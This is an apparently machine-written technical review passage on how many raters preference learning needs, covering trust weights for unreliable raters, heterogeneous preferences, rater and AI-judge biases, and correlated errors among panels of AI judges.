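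The average of c² also determines how many labels a crowdsourcing project needs. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, call it q and consider tasks with a definite right answer, such as whether an image is suitable for children. To get all but a fraction δ of the answers right, it is both necessary and sufficient to collect on the order of

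(1/q) ln(1/δ)

labels per task. For an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 18 labels in the first panel and 9 in the third, before constants. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% takes only half as many labels again.

Their algorithm achieves this rate without being given anyone's quality, because it estimates quality from how often workers agree. Suppose Ann and Bea each flip 10% of their labels and Cat flips 40%, so their qualities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Ann and Bea agree on 82% of tasks, and each of them agrees with Cat on 58%. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of the two workers' qualities, which is 0.64 for Ann and Bea and 0.16 for each of the other two pairs. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the third gives her squared quality, 0.64 × 0.16/0.16 = 0.64, so her quality is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for Cat.

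However, a square root can be positive or negative. If all three reversed every answer, they would still agree equally often. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that the average worker is right more than half the time. They also assume that all tasks are equally hard and that the developer can't rehire a worker who did well. Under those conditions, using earlier answers to decide whom to ask and what to ask them doesn't improve the rate.

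A developer who can rehire raters may do better by finding the most precise one and relying on her. Anand, Luo and Saha (2026), in *One Good Source is All You Need*, analyse a learner that chooses one of d options and one of M sources in each round, then observes the option's value plus that source's noise. All the sources are unbiased, and source j has an unknown standard deviation σ_j. The algorithm, SOAR, first queries every source repeatedly about one fixed option and drops those that are clearly noisier than the best. From then on it picks the option with the highest plausible value and the source with the lowest plausible variance. Over K rounds, and apart from the cost of the initial queries, its regret is at most of the order of

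σ*√(dK) + √(d(σ₁² + … + σ_M²)),

where σ* is the standard deviation of the most precise source. The first term is what a learner would pay if it had known the best source from the start. The second doesn't grow with K.

The initial queries can add more regret than both terms. The full theorem replaces σ* with σ* + c, where c is a tolerance that the developer sets, and the number of initial queries grows as 1/c⁴. With noise between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.5, ten sources and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 128,000 queries to each source. In experiments, including one built from 15 reviewers' ratings of 500 films, SOAR had less regret than choosing sources at random and than identifying the best source before learning about the options.

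SOAR doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because the variance of a rater's labels is a poor measure of the rater's quality. When two outputs are nearly tied, an accurate rater's labels vary as much as coin tosses. If a rater always prefers the learner's output, his labels have no variance, so SOAR would choose him. The assumption that every source is unbiased rules him out, but a developer can't check that assumption from the variances.

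A rater can also be careful but misinformed. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence by β, how consistently her choices follow her own opinion, and λ, how close that opinion is to the truth. The weight she gives each feature of an output differs from the true weight by a random error with variance 1/λ². More labels from the same rater average out her inconsistency but leave this error in place. If M raters have independent errors, averaging across them reduces the variance to 1/(λ²M), just as it reduced s² to s²/M.

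Their algorithm begins with an offline dataset from one such rater and then collects its own comparisons. In simulations on two small control problems, the final policy was better when the rater was more consistent or better informed. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that a learner had substantially lower regret when it was told the rater's competence. Their theorem gives weaker support for the benefit of a larger λ, because it relies on a bound on how often the rater departs from her own scores, and this bound, as printed, gets worse as λ grows.

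### Learning whom to trust

In practice, nobody hands the developer a list of the raters' qualities. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip*, propose learning them together with the reward. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives rater m a trust weight a_m and models the probability that she prefers output τ to output τ′ as

σ(a_m(R(τ) − R(τ′))).

The method then adjusts the reward function R and all the trust weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. When a rater's labels agree with the current reward, her weight rises. The weight of a rater who answers at random stays near zero. If a rater consistently prefers the worse output, her weight becomes negative and the method reverses her labels, so it can learn from a rater whom a filter would discard. To keep training stable, the method limits the weights to between −1 and 1 and rescales them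 so that the largest has absolute value 1.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the new method on simulated robots with simulated raters. Three raters were reliable and a fourth reversed every preference. When the task was to push an object into a target area, the new method did almost as well as a learner that saw the true reward, while the standard method, which trusts all raters equally, failed to learn the task. On a running task, the new method again did better than the alternatives but fell short of the learner with the true reward. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, the new method did about as well on the running task as the alternatives.

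They report exact scores for a walking task with five raters and different numbers of labels in total:

| Panel | 500 labels | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reliable | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 reliable, 1 reversed | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 reliable, 2 reversed | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 reliable, 3 random | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 reliable, 2 random, 1 reversed | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
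| 2 reliable, 3 reversed | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

Two reversed raters out of five did no harm with 5,000 labels or more, but they did severe harm with few labels, because the method had too little data to tell the raters apart. When most raters were reversed, more labels made the result worse. The panel with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed rater is harder to explain. Its reliable raters outnumber the reversed one, yet its score fell from 829 to 66 when the number of labels doubled. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward can misdirect later data collection. The scores cover only their method, so they don't show how much the trust weights contributed on this task.

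The method fails with a reversed majority because changing the sign of the reward and of every trust weight leaves all the label probabilities the same. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters for ranking outputs, provided the weights are rescaled and the raters' comparisons overlap enough. The labels can't resolve it, just as rates of agreement couldn't in the case of Ann, Bea and Cat. The method starts every weight at a small positive value and relies on reliable raters to outweigh the rest.

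No method of this kind can detect a bias that all the raters share. If everyone overrates long answers to the same degree, a reward function that includes a bonus for length fits the labels perfectly while the method fully trusts every rater. The labels would be the same if users really did value length that much. The theorem on ambiguity doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every rater judges by the true reward, apart from her trust weight.

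Shared bias can even make bad raters look good. Three raters who ignored quality and always chose the longer answer would agree on every task, so the calculation from agreement rates would give each of them a perfect score. Karger and colleagues note that one can define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd believes, but that leaves no independent standard for judging whether the crowd is wrong.

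An accurate rater among biased ones fares even worse. Suppose nine raters are like those in the earlier example, who give the short, good answer a 45% chance of beating the reference and the long, mediocre answer 65%. A tenth rater has the ideal oracle's probabilities, 60% and 50%, and everyone judges each answer equally often. The nine largely determine the fitted reward, which ranks the long answer first and the short one last. The tenth rater's best-fitting trust weight is then about −0.2, so the method treats the only accurate rater as mildly adversarial and reads her labels in reverse. With a median, the nine would outvote her, and a filter that keeps sources close to the majority might drop her.

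Detecting a shared bias requires labels from a trusted judge outside the panel, but a large bias takes few of them. The nine raters overrate the long answer by 15 points. With 100 trusted labels on that answer, its win rate would have a standard error of five points, so the bias would show up as a gap of three standard errors. Detecting a shared bias of one point with the same confidence would take about 22,500 trusted labels.

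## When raters disagree about the goal

Labels from a trusted judge can expose a bias that all raters share, but only if people agree on what the judge should prefer. They usually agree on factual questions, such as who the South African president is, but two careful raters can disagree permanently about how long an answer should be without either being wrong.

Shi and colleagues count disagreement over verbosity as corruption, whereas other work treats differing preferences as several valid objectives. To apply Shi and colleagues' bounds to users with mixed tastes, a developer first has to choose whose preferences the oracle follows, and ω depends on that choice.

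### Whose preferences define ω

Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones. The reference answer is long, and the learner can match it or give a short answer. Users who like short answers prefer the short one 80% of the time, and the others prefer it 20% of the time. If the learner shows the short answer in all 10,000 episodes, each rater's total corruption depends on the oracle:

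| Oracle follows | Chance it prefers the short answer | Corruption, raters who like short | Corruption, raters who like long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 0.80 | 0 | 6,000 |
| The minority | 0.20 | 6,000 | 0 |
| The average user | 0.56 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

The raters behave identically in all three rows. No oracle brings ω below 3,000, because the two groups' probabilities are 0.6 apart, so any value is at least 0.3 away from one of them. The two-world floor on regret stops growing once ω reaches 2,500, so the general bound is at its worst whichever oracle is chosen.

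The real outcome varies much more when raters are drawn at random. If the standard is the average user's preference, the raters' disagreement acts like personal biases, which cancel in a large panel. The mix of tastes makes a panel of 100 wrong by about three percentage points and a panel of 10,000 by about 0.3. If the standard is the minority's preference, any large panel is off by about 36 points. A learner that follows such a panel settles on the short answer, and extra raters only help it settle sooner. By the minority's standard, it then loses 0.3 per episode, or about 3,000 in total.

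When raters disagree about the goal, methods that guard against bad sources also favor some raters' preferences over others'. Majority filters and trust weights can discard or reverse the labels of a single accurate rater, and they can do the same to the labels of everyone who likes long answers.

### What pooled labels cannot show

The "average user" in the table is defined by averaging people's preference probabilities, which a developer can estimate from pooled labels. A developer may instead want the answer with the highest average reward, so that people who care more count for more. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses more consistently when the difference in reward between two answers is larger. Someone who chooses one answer over another 80% of the time has a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

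Here are two populations with the same 60/40 split:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like short: chance of choosing it | 80% | 93% |
| Their reward lead for the short answer | 1.39 | 2.59 |
| Users who like long: chance of choosing short | 20% | 0.5% |
| Their reward lead for the long answer | 1.39 | 5.29 |
| Share of pooled labels for the short answer | 56% | 56% |
| Average reward lead of the short answer | +0.28 | −0.57 |

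The short answer is better on average in population A, and the long one is better on average in population B. But if each rater gives one anonymous label, the labels in both populations are independent draws from the same 56/44 distribution. Even a million raters therefore provide no information about which population they come from. A learner that mixes the two answers in the best proportion still falls short by about 0.19 per episode in one of the populations.

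Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. It includes anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instruction she followed. They prove that even unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers can't always reveal which have higher average utility. Their proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to Bradley-Terry raters, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to any continuous preference model.

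A standard reward model does learn something from pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking agrees with average reward if people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Tastes for length can break that condition, as an example by Shirali and colleagues shows. Three equally common types of user give these rewards to summaries:

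| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the other two, so it has the highest Borda count. A learner with few labels may pick a better summary by luck, but one with several hundred thousand labels will almost certainly pick the medium one.

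The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses comes first, even though nobody's preferences change. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions to see how often this could happen with real opinions. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%).

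### More labels from the same rater

In the 60/40 example, the developer can tell the populations apart by asking each rater twice. If her two answers are independent given her taste, a random rater chooses the short answer both times with probability 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.40 in population A and 0.52 in population B. With about 160 raters, this difference would be three standard errors.

This fails if raters remember their first answer and repeat it, because the rate is then 56% in both populations. Shirali and colleagues instead train a model on pairs of labels from the same person, possibly on different prompts, to estimate how much people's reward differences vary. They use that estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction is approximate because two labels per rater determine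 only the average and spread of raters' win rates. Even two groups have three unknowns, the size of one group and the win rate in each, so recovering them exactly takes at least three labels per rater.

The setup of Shi and colleagues already provides linked labels, since the same M sources judge every episode. Averaging the labels discards the links.

If the developer also knows each rater's type and asks every type about every comparison, Shirali and colleagues can recover the policy that is best for average reward. Their method uses only the comparisons on which all raters agree. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the short answer are e raised to the sum, over all raters, of the short answer's reward minus the long answer's. With three raters who like short answers and two who like long ones, unanimous votes favour the short answer by 4 to 1 in population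 A and the long answer by 17 to 1 in population B.

But such a panel is unanimous in only 2.6% of comparisons in population A and about one in 2,800 in population B. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that yields the right policy must ignore the comparisons on which the panel disagrees. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the labels but requires more training and storage.

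A test of the unanimous method used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on labels from three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. A standard reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked answers in line with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. The gain is modest, and the comparison doesn't account for the repeated sampling of labels needed until all three types agreed.

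A developer can look for signs of disagreement even when nobody has recorded who gave which label. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They applied it to a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data.

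Using the ranges also reduced the preference for harmful responses. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so for 13.4%, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The impossibility result still applies to the method. It treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, even though someone who likes long answers tends to dislike short ones.

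### The worst-case loss with unlimited labels

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a learner can lose because people have different preferences. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the policy is optimal, and 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

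In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. A larger β means more consistent choices. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

Suppose 30% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 70% get 0 from the special answer and 0.195 from each of the others. At β = 4.6, the special answer wins 50% of its comparisons (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.29), and all the other answers tie with each other. The special answer's average utility is 0.30, and every other answer's is about 0.14. A learner with one label per user can only guess, and if there are many answers, it will almost always pick one with less than half the average utility of the best.

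If the minority is smaller and the majority's preference is correspondingly weaker, the ratio rises towards

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many answers. Their definition takes the number of users to infinity, so hiring more raters can't reduce it.

RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis. Both can do worse than Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time in the pooled comparisons. For large β, the worst-case losses are:

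| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and the order of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one label per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

RLHF's exponential loss occurs when most comparisons involve an answer the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the trained policy must choose between. If developers also select pairs in a correlated way, so that some pairs appear far more often than others, the loss has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy, so the exponential result may not apply to projects that collect comparisons that way.

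When each user gives two or more labels, the lower bound covers only methods that rarely choose an answer that loses a pairwise vote to every other answer. A method that linked each user's labels could perhaps find the special answer, but it might have to choose an answer that a majority rejects in every comparison.

### Separate rewards for people and groups

If developers know who gave each label, they can fit a separate reward for each person. In Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, a simple example shows the possible gain. Half the users give options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 1 − ε, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 1 − ε. If everyone always chooses the option with the higher reward, all pairs tie in the pooled labels. Choosing at random earns less than 2/3 on average, while the compromise, C, earns 1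 − ε. (Zhong and colleagues name B as the better choice, but their numbers favour C.)

Learning a separate reward for each rater requires more labels from each one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that all raters' rewards use the same k learned features but weight them differently. Labels from all raters help to learn the features. But if each rater gives n labels, the squared error in her own weights is of order k/n. Adding raters doesn't improve this rate, because each new rater brings k more weights to learn. For raters with too few labels, Park and colleagues propose fitting one reward per cluster of similar raters, which reduces noise but biases the reward for anyone who differs from her cluster.

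Zhong and colleagues give explicit rates for M people with n labels each. Everyone's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the weights vary between people in only r directions. Leaving out a small term and constants, the error in each person's reward is at most

√(r²/n + dr² ln d/(Mn)).

With 100 features, five directions and 1,000 labels per person, this gives:

| People (M) | Error in each person's reward |
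|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |

Learning from one person's labels alone gives an error of about √(d/n), or 0.32, so sharing data starts to improve the guarantee at around 150 people. Because r²/n doesn't depend on M, the number of people, the guarantee hardly improves beyond a few thousand people. Zhong and colleagues conclude that on the order of r² labels per person can be enough, but their theorem requires many more than d labels per person, which is much stricter when r² is small compared with d.

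The developer then has to combine the rewards. Zhong and colleagues analyse three welfare functions: the sum of everyone's rewards (utilitarian), the product of everyone's gains over their worst option (Nash), and the smallest such gain (leximin). For all three, they guarantee a shortfall of at most order M times the error above, multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the relevant answers. For Nash welfare, they also prove a lower bound of order M√(r/n), multiplied by a coverage constant. This lower bound, divided by M, doesn't shrink as more people join.

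Their upper bounds may be too pessimistic for the other two functions. With a single prompt, if everyone's estimated gain is within 0.1 of the truth, then so is the estimate of the smallest gain, and the leximin bound doesn't need the factor M. In a sum, independent errors in people's rewards should partly cancel, so noise in the average reward falls roughly as 1/√M. The errors cancel this way only if each rater gives enough labels for a nearly unbiased estimate of her own reward, and with one label each, the average reward isn't identifiable.

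Nash and leximin welfare also need a zero point for each person's reward. Adding a constant to one person's rewards leaves her labels unchanged but may change who appears worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, among rules that combine people's rewards for the same answer, only weighted sums avoid this problem. Zhong and colleagues avoid it by setting each person's reward for her worst option to zero, which makes everyone's welfare depend on which options are available.

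A developer who wants the policy to serve the worst-off group needs accurate estimates for every group. If G groups supply equal shares of M raters, each group's estimates come from M/G raters, and the noise term grows from √(K/M) to √(GK/M). In a randomly drawn panel of 100, a group that makes up 5% of users has about five raters, so its estimates have about 4.5 times as much noise as those for the whole panel. Adding raters from other groups doesn't reduce this noise unless the groups share features.

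### The case for a single target

Many disagreements have a right answer. Park and colleagues contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which makes the best phones. A rater who dissents about company size is wrong, and giving her a personal reward model would preserve her mistake. Shirali and colleagues point out that a developer may also need a single policy because the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, or because truth and safety matter more than individual taste.

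A developer can also choose the average user's preference probability as the target. Pooled labels from randomly drawn raters reveal this probability. The earlier bounds then apply, with disagreement treated as sampling error. By this standard, the medium-length summary is the best of the three.

Average reward isn't obviously fairer, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose. A user who cares deeply but clicks carelessly therefore gets little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also give an example of the opposite danger, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students to leave out information about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Most users gain a little from the omission, but the students who need the grants lose a great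 deal.

Raters can also exploit a system that gives more weight to strong preferences. Suppose a rater prefers long answers 80% of the time but chooses them 99.5% of the time. Her influence on the average preference probability, measured from an even split, rises from 0.30 to 0.495, while her influence on average reward nearly quadruples, from 1.39 to 5.29. Park and colleagues propose charging raters according to how their reports affect the result, so that honest reporting is in their interest. This requires raters to report probabilities instead of binary choices, and the developer has to know how raters trade money against influence.

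## How noisy, biased and correlated real feedback is

The bounds of Shi and colleagues take the size of the raters' errors as given. A developer who wants to use them needs to know how often real raters err, how much of that error they share, and how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges amounts to. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide rough estimates of these quantities, but there is much less evidence on how much extra raters improve the trained model.

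### Agreement between raters

The easiest quantity to measure is how often two raters give the same label. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 samples, compared with 60–75% elsewhere.

Under some assumptions, agreement reveals how much a label is worth. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and two raters each miss it with probability η, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is A = (1 − η)² + η². Rearranging gives

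(1 − 2η)² = 2A − 1.

The left-hand side is the share of a clean label's information that survives random flips at rate η.

| Agreement (A) | Error rate of each rater (η) | Worth of a label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.20 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.80 |

Raising agreement from 60% to 80% would therefore triple the worth of each label.

The formula also holds for a large pool of raters of unequal quality, if A is the average agreement between pairs and every rater gets equal weight. It is less reliable for close comparisons, because low agreement can come from careless raters or from answers of nearly equal quality. For example, two raters who judge exactly like the ideal oracle agree only 52% of the time about an answer with a 60% win rate (0.6² + 0.4²). The formula gives their labels a value of 0.04, although neither rater has any corruption.

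Differences in taste also lower agreement between people, but they can't explain why one person gives two different answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If the two choices are independent, 68% makes a label worth 0.36 of a clean one, even by the rater's own standard. The sample is small, and the gap between 74% and 59% is only about 1.4 standard errors. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change of mind, and a forced choice wouldn't have allowed that answer.

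*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistency in existing datasets by comparing the scores each rater gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

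Published agreement figures can also be much too high. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) collected three to five labels on each of more than 40,000 comparisons, from over 6,400 annotators. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they calculated it after keeping only the three labels on each comparison that agreed most, and dropping comparisons on which even those three differed widely. If five raters toss coins between two options, at least three always agree, so the same filter would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is milder on the six-point scale they used, but 0.89 still doesn't measure how often two of their annotators agreed.

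### What agreement cannot reveal

A shared bias makes labels look better than they are, as with the three raters who always chose the longer answer. If two raters each choose the longer of two equally good answers with probability 0.8, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The formula gives their labels a value of 0.36, although the labels contain no information about quality.

The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. This would indicate high accuracy if their errors were independent, but shared biases would also produce high agreement.

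Comparing raters with an outside standard avoids this problem. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects earlier estimates of this kind. Crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, differed from a reference standard 19–37% of the time. This is higher than the 11–16% error rate that the table gives for agreement of 73–80%. Shared errors could explain the gap, but so could harder comparisons or mistakes in the reference standard.

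### Measured biases

Earlier figures on length, such as the finding that a preference for longer answers matches 57% of human labels, don't show whether raters liked the length itself or the extra content. To separate the two, researchers change one feature of an answer and keep the rest as constant as they can.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this for AI judges. For each type of bias, it takes 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and alters a feature that should be irrelevant to the task. The types include length and assertiveness (favouring confident answers over hedged ones). For every type except length, the benchmark leaves out pairs whose rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one, so that length doesn't distort the result.

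*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also uses human judges. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, and the judges compare the two versions in 100 cases per feature. The study then measures how often a preference model favours the exaggerated version (its skew) and how often it disagrees with the human majority (its miscalibration). Both measures are necessary. If a model favours the exaggerated version 75% of the time and people do so 50% of the time, the model's net bias is 25 points, not 75. But the study treats the human majority as the ideal oracle, so it will find no net bias if people fall for flattery as often as the model does.

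Some biases of AI judges are easy to detect because they involve features that are irrelevant to an answer's quality, such as its label. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of answers. All nine favoured the answer labelled A, although the order was random and the prompt warned against this. Human raters can avoid this bias. In HelpSteer3, the annotators as a group barely favoured either position, with an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

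AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the model's accuracy.

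A likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of less accurate models and lowers those of more accurate ones. A learner trained on such a judge's labels would be rewarded for copying the judge's mistakes.

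Instructions may give human raters a shared bias. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other left more room for mistakes. Before comparing them, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

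People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was fairly small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, meaning that a random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis covers 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and includes only the answers they felt extremely confident about. Since the videos may also have changed how confident people felt, this filter could have distorted the result.

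If a developer shows every labeller the same misleading demonstration, hiring more labellers won't remove the effect. Dandekar and colleagues simulated how a labeller's false beliefs about an agent affect its training, using a small grid world with cliffs. When the labeller wrongly believed that a perfect agent moved at random 10% of the time, the trained agent's average return fell from 7.9 to 3.5. But an agent that really did move at random 10% of the time earned more when the labeller wrongly thought it perfect (3.1) than when the labeller knew the truth (1.5).

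### How many independent votes a panel of AI judges has

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time in the second, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

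Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time are right or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports the pattern in a test from October 2026, where models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

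A comparison of two outputs has only one wrong answer, so the correlation between judges' errors on preference labels depends on how often they are wrong on the same comparisons. Several studies from 2026 measure this correlation and use the earlier formula to convert it into an effective number of judges. Kohli did this for the nine judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested five open-weight models with two prompts each, as well as newer proprietary models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labelling product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts.

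| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, preferences | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six proprietary and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

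If these numbers carried over to regret, nine judges would reduce the noise term by a factor of about 1.5, instead of the 3 that independent judges would give. Five judges in Kohli's panel are equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and the other four add only 0.22. This flattening is weak evidence for a plateau because it follows almost automatically from putting the average correlation into the formula.

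Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found almost no difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined two families. Hossain and colleagues found that proprietary models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). These errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number in the table.

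A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better labels. On a set of 400 preference pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. The mixed panel of 11 reached only 91.5%, because many of its members were less accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, where the three models averaged only 71%, the mixed panel reached 71.3% and the three models' majority vote 68.0%. The three models' remaining errors are hard to remove by voting because they are correlated. Two judges with an error rate of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of comparisons, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

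The effective number of raters can also make correlated errors look more harmful than they are. Suppose raters err on 10% of easy comparisons and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Even if the raters never influence each other, their errors have a correlation of 0.12, because they all err more often on the same comparisons. The effective number then can't exceed about eight, however many raters there are. But a majority vote of a large enough panel would get every comparison right, since most raters are right even on the hard ones.

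Kohli checked whether difficulty explained the correlation between the judges' errors, using the task about relations between sentences, for which 100 people had judged each item. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.06, but the actual correlation was 0.39, so most of the judges' shared errors must come from something else. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

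More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much. One method Kohli tested estimates each judge's quality from the votes alone, as in the crowdsourcing example with Ann, Bea and Cat. It scored 70.7%, while a simple majority scored 72.0%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and the best judge beat the panel on the other three tasks. In the Colombian law test, the best model scored 90.5% and a majority of 15 models scored 84.3%. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge.

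These comparisons with the best judge are somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer can't identify that judge without the right answers. The average judge scored about 67.5% in Kohli's main test, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher.

People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.17. But these tests used the human majority's answer as the right one, so any error that most people shared counted as correct. The estimate also treats the annotators as interchangeable, which hides differences between individuals.

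### What happens to the trained model

If the theory describes practice, the trained model's shortfall should shrink roughly as 1/√M as the number of raters, M, grows, then level off at a point set by the raters' shared errors. Most experiments vary the share of wrong labels rather than the number of raters.

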